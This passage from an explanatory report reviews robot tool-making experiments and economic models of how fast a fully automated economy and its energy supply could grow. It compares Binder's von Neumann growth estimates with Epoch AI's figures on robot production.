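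*Towards Task-Specific Modular Gripper Fingers* (2022) automated more of the physical work. Two 3D printers and a robot arm produced gripper fingertips, and a second arm picked them up with a quick-change mechanism and tested how firmly they held objects. The system made three different fingertips and used them to pick up and insert parts. Fully automatic design remained a goal for later work.

In *PaperBot* (2024), a two-armed robot learned by trial and error to design, make and use paper tools. It folded and threw aeroplanes and cut out grippers, measuring success by how far a plane flew or how hard a gripper squeezed. It learned in the real world because airflow, friction and the bending of paper are hard to simulate accurately. Paper also suits physical trials because a failed design wastes only a sheet.

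*PaperBot* is the strongest of these demonstrations because the system designed its tools and also made them without manual help from people. It used one material and made two kinds of object, which people had chosen. The evidence for solid tools covers only designs that people print and mount for the robot.

### How much the AI system contributed

Success depends on the whole set-up, so a high score alone does not show how good the AI system is at making tools.

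| System | What it worked out or did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues' robot arm | Chose parts and joined them | The parts and a model of the tool |
| RoboTool | Planned the task and wrote the robot's code | Software to interpret the scene |
| RobotSmith | Designed the tool and planned its use | A score for each task, the simulator, the 3D generator and the printing |
| HOT | Chose the structure, shape and movements | The milestones and score, the blocks, the simulator, the printing and the mounting |
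| The fingertip system | Made, fitted and tested the fingertips | The designs |
| *PaperBot* | Designed, made and tested paper tools | The robot, the paper and the kinds of tool |

One way to separate these contributions is to remove or replace one component at a time, as RobotSmith does. A fairer comparison with human designers would also give them the same simulator, printer and number of attempts as the AI system. If the humans did equally well, much of the AI system's success would be due to the equipment.

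All these systems also started with a working robot, and someone had already decided that a tool was needed. In HOT's bolt task, people had set milestones that gave credit for partial progress, so the program could learn from failed attempts. An agent facing an unfamiliar machine would first have to work out what counts as progress.

### What would count as the next step

In the next demonstration, a system would design, make and use a physical tool by itself. Its only instruction would be a goal, such as removing a stuck bolt, and it would have a 3D printer, some plastic and a robot arm. It would have to decide whether a tool would help, design one, print it, fit it to the arm and try it. If the tool broke or slipped, the system would have to find out why and make a better one, without anyone touching the equipment.

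A convincing test would use many goals that the system's developers had not seen, and vary the starting positions. The researchers would report every attempt, including the time and material used. They would also test the same robot without a tool and with an ordinary shop-bought tool. They should include some tasks that don't justify making a new tool, so that a system that always builds one does not get a perfect score.

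Metal tools and tools with moving parts would be harder to make, because the system would have to control several manufacturing processes and assemble the parts. A system that could also make and fit replacement parts for its own printer would begin to increase its closure.

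## How fast machines and energy supply can grow

A workshop with full closure could make every part of a second workshop, but the copy might take a month or a century. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also found a way to calculate how long a whole economy would take to copy itself. The *von Neumann growth rate* is the fastest rate at which a production system can expand if it reinvests all its output.

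### One good

Suppose an economy makes only steel, which serves as both its raw material and its machinery. It makes 100 tonnes a year with 80 tonnes of machinery. Production uses up 50 tonnes as raw material, and replacing worn-out machinery takes another 4. The remaining 46 tonnes become new machinery, so the stock grows at a rate of 46/80, or 0.575 a year.

In general, let *a* be the share of output used up as inputs, *k* the capital needed per unit of yearly output, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. Then

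*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − δ.

In the example, *a* is 0.5, *k* is 0.8 and δ is 0.05. New machinery starts making more machinery straight away, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is (ln 2)/*g*, or about 1.2 years.

If the economy ran its machinery twice as many hours, *k* would halve and the doubling time would fall to seven months. Making the machinery last twice as long would barely help, because wear takes only 4 of the 100 tonnes. If people consumed half of what remains after inputs, the growth rate would fall to 0.26 and doubling would take 2.6 years.

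### Hundreds of industries

With several industries, growth also depends on their relative sizes. Suppose a steelworks needs one machine for each tonne it makes a year, a machine shop needs half a machine for each machine it makes a year, and every machine contains a tonne of steel. Making 100 machines a year then takes 100 machines in steelworks and 50 in machine shops. If nothing wears out, a stock of 150 machines gains 100 a year, a growth rate of 0.67.

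An economy with the same 150 machines but only 30 of them in steelworks has steel for 30 new machines a year, so it starts out growing at a rate of 0.2 a year. It has to send new machines to the steelworks until it reaches the right mix.

Governments publish *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other. Let *x* be the list of all industries' yearly outputs. For each unit of output, table *A* gives the inputs an industry uses up, *B* the capital it needs, and *D* the capital that wears out each year. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then

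*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

This is the steel formula rearranged when there is only one industry. For an economy with many industries, a standard theorem guarantees that there is a maximum growth rate and a single mix of industries that can sustain it.

### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the American economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts. He used the 2017 tables for 398 industries and official figures on each industry's capital and how fast it wears out. He assumed that AI systems and robots could do all human work, and that every industry would keep its present production methods.

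He found that the growth rate would be 0.61 a year if labour cost nothing and plants kept their present hours. He then increased the hours and added the main costs and delays one at a time.

| Added in turn | Present hours | Day and night, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
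| Twice the capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an economy run by robots to fall between the last two columns. After accounting for delays, it would grow at a rate between 0.59 and 0.95 a year, doubling every 9 to 14 months. Coarser tables for other rich countries, with free labour and present hours, mostly gave rates between 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France, so the result does not depend on conditions specific to the United States.

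Today's economy grows far more slowly because it cannot manufacture workers. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that new factories are of little use without people to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace what wears out.

Having to build robots and computers slows growth only a little. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. He also assumes that one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can do the thinking of about 130 workers. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robots and data centres together make up only about 2 per cent of output, while construction makes up 19.5 per cent and machinery 17.1 per cent.

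When he made both robots and computing ten times as expensive, the rate in the middle column fell from 0.79 to 0.46. Tenfold is a weak test for computing, because his figure comes from estimates of the human brain's processing power that differ by a factor of up to 10,000. In a forum reply under the name djbinder, he accepts that growth could slow strongly if computing cost 1,000 times more, but he expects computing costs to fall soon.

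### Ore, oil and electricity

Fast growth forces miners to use lower-grade deposits. The average copper content of ore has already fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today. Binder estimates that an economy five times today's size would have to mine ore with about 0.25 per cent copper, using twice the capital per tonne. At ten times today's size, the grade would approach 0.1 per cent. Below roughly that level, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

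Even so, he finds that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Mining is a small part of the economy, iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

Oil is a bigger problem. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that building another economy as large as today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and reaching five times today's size would take at least 2,500 billion. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, though on a much smaller scale. Coal could last far longer than oil, but burning that much of it would severely damage the climate.

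The alternative is to run everything on electricity. Binder intends the third row of his table to cover this switch as well as poorer ores, but his detailed model gives growth rates below the table's 0.70. The rate is 0.50 with plants running day and night on nuclear power at projected 2030 costs, and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. If construction delays then reduced these rates by the same proportion as in the table, the economy would double every 1.6 to 1.8 years. The commenter also objects that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and more batteries would slow growth further. In his later article, Binder says that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

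### Construction delays

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction. Let *b* be the growth rate without any delay, and suppose that new equipment starts work a time τ after other equipment makes it. The equipment starting work today came from the smaller stock that existed at the earlier time, so, leaving out wear,

*g* = *b* × e^(−*g*τ).

With *b* = 0.6 and a delay of half a year, *g* is about 0.47. If better methods raised *b* tenfold to 6, *g* would rise only to 2.1, because waiting for equipment to start work would take up most of each doubling. Delays therefore limit growth more when everything else is faster.

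Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders use materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. In his model, raising the average building delay to two years lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.49.

The last row of the table uses a standard economic model of saving, in which output grows at (*g* − ρ)/η. ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and η is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consuming little now and much more later. Binder's results match values of about 0.1 for ρ and 1.5 for η. He has little confidence in any one model of saving, because countries in an arms race might reinvest almost everything and people who feared a catastrophe might reinvest little.

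### Starting from today's economy

The United States has too many shops and houses, and too few steelworks and machine factories, to grow at the maximum rate. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest route to the right mix of buildings and factories without consumption ever falling below today's level. It tracks the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and power stations require a lot of capital.

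If plants run day and night and there are no construction delays, utilities' output doubles in 2.4 years. If the economy saves half its output and construction takes half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3 years. Machinery and metals grow much faster at first because they start from a small base.

In a simpler model by Binder, much smaller investments delay this growth by only several years. The model assumes that investors put a fixed share of national output each year into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13 per cent a year, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve years, because most of the automated sector's growth comes from its own reinvestment.

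Reusing existing buildings and machinery would bring the first doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most. Most of this capital is housing or makes things people still need. Converting car plants, as Kokotajlo expects, could still speed up robot production, but the robots would soon need more electricity and steel than existing industries could supply.

### Faster methods

Firms chose today's methods when labour was expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how fast the economy could grow if firms instead chose existing or older technology that suits cheap robot labour. For example, a mining company without human staff would need no offices, canteens or payroll department. Firms could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so what a 30-year machine produces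 in its last decades hardly affects growth.

Some old methods would be useful again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which employed more people per tonne than a modern mill but needed less machinery. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident about removing what only human workers need, which raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88 with plants running day and night. The gain from cheaper machines is less certain because nobody has worked out how far engineers could simplify each one.

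### An upper bound from energy

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is about how fast energy supply could grow with decades of better engineering. A power source's *energy payback time*, *T*, is how long the source takes to produce the energy used to build it. If making a solar panel takes 100 megajoules and it delivers 10 megajoules a day, *T* is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than 1/*T*, however cheap everything else becomes.

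Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because they contain enough material to survive for decades outdoors. Binder designs a system to last one year, with plastic-film panels that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and roll out on the ground. With iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate the energy used to build it in 10.4 days. If making each material took only the physical minimum of energy, this would fall to 3.4 days.

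Building the factories takes energy too. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new, so each has made few panels over which to spread the energy used to build it. Binder estimates that this raises the payback time to 10.4 + 154*g* days, where *g* is the growth rate per day. Since *g* cannot exceed 1 divided by the payback time, the limit is where

*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1.

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across his designs, the shortest doubling time for energy supply ranges from about ten days to a month.

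These designs rely on parts that nobody has yet made at this scale or tested for long enough. Researchers have shown the batteries' catalyst working for hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Energy is also only one limit. Binder calculates that with present methods, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. He thinks vehicles, robots and chips could be even harder to speed up because they need longer supply chains.

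### What the calculations take for granted

Binder assumes full automation in his series and does not estimate when or whether it will happen. He assumes the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already complete. A reader who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

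Binder considers what would happen if robots could do almost everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At his growth rates, that would take about three to five years. But the freed workers would have to learn the job, which could be anything from wiring a house to adjusting a lithography machine. Once everyone was doing the remaining task, output could grow only as fast as people got better at it or machines took it over. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and argue that they restrain explosive growth.

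A second problem is that sector averages can hide a shortage of a single part. Binder had no table entry for humanoid robots, so he made one by combining 40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment. In his model, a robot therefore needs a certain value of average machinery but no particular gear, even though pumps of the same value cannot replace a gear that is scarce.

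A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff* had thought that doubling production of the most advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling the rest of the economy, though they still expect fast growth. Binder replies that chips need only a small share of total capital, and that if chip plants take longer to build, the economy can build more of them at once. That works if every supplier to those plants can expand too. He concedes that he may have missed a shortage because it was "hidden within a larger sector". As with imported parts, lacking even a tiny share of inputs can stop growth once stocks run out.

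The von Neumann growth rate does not account for the limited supply of land. At a sunny site, Binder's plastic panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre on average. Generating 18 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now, would take 450,000 square kilometres, about the area of Sweden. A little over eight more doublings would cover all the land on Earth, which would take six to ten years at 9 to 14 months per doubling. Even a correct estimate of a high growth rate can therefore apply for only a few years.

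The calculations also leave out permits and politics. In the third part of the series, Binder removes all regulatory time from his fastest construction schedules. In his later article, he accepts that rules will slow the use of robots, but argues that some country would allow the robots because the profits would be enormous. That is a prediction about governments, and it cannot be tested with input-output tables. Looser rules in another country may also be little help to an agent that needs a building permit next month.

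### How fast factories can make robots now

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from estimates of how many robots of five types manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
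| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The average doubling time across the types is about 3 years, but no type is growing at exactly that rate. Denain and Rivière distrust the figure for humanoids, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

Humanoids also need precise gears that are in short supply. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so each major joint has a *reducer*, a set of gears that lowers the speed and raises the force. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, along with other types. Manufacturers worldwide make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers of this precision a year. Even if no other industry bought these reducers, either supply would be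 enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

This limit is about 30 times the 2025 output of humanoid robots. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach the limit in about two and a half years. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, which would lower the limit.

Denain and Rivière expect the limit to rise, because making reducers takes precise machining but no clean rooms. Current plans imply about four times today's output by 2030. A sudden jump in demand for useful robots could raise output 10 to 30 times. New robot factories would also take at least 6 to 9 months each in China and usually over two years in the West.

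To see how much urgency helps, they looked at past emergencies. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold afterwards. In the closest comparisons, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2, which would give established types of robot a doubling time of 10 to 16 months. They conclude that if demand for humanoids jumped at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

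### How both can be right

Binder calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow once its industries are in the right proportions. Denain and Rivière estimate what today's industry can do while people still run it, and they mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. Both estimates could therefore be right, with a doubling time of 3 years now and about a year later. In the same way, the economy with too few steelworks starts growing at a rate of 0.2 and can eventually reach 0.67.

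The reducer shortage is consistent with both accounts. The present supply of reducers limits how many humanoid robots factories can make. Binder's growing economy would have to build more reducer factories, and nothing in the study suggests that this is impossible. But when parts are this scarce, his averages can make growth in the early years look easier than it would be.

Binder's forecast for the first few years is fairly close to Denain and Rivière's. Binder forecasts more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation. If production doubles every year, factories would have to be making about 7 million a year by the end of the third year. Denain and Rivière consider that rate plausible three years after a jump in demand, although it is more than twice what they call clearly achievable. The comparison is rough because Binder counts from the point when machines can already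 do all the work.

On that path, there would be millions of robots within about three years, which is how many Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI needs. The total would reach 100 million, the bottom of Lee's range, after a little over six years. If production doubled only every three years after year three, reaching 100 million would take about nine years. Both projections depend on the robots continuing to work, and Lee doubts that early ones will last.
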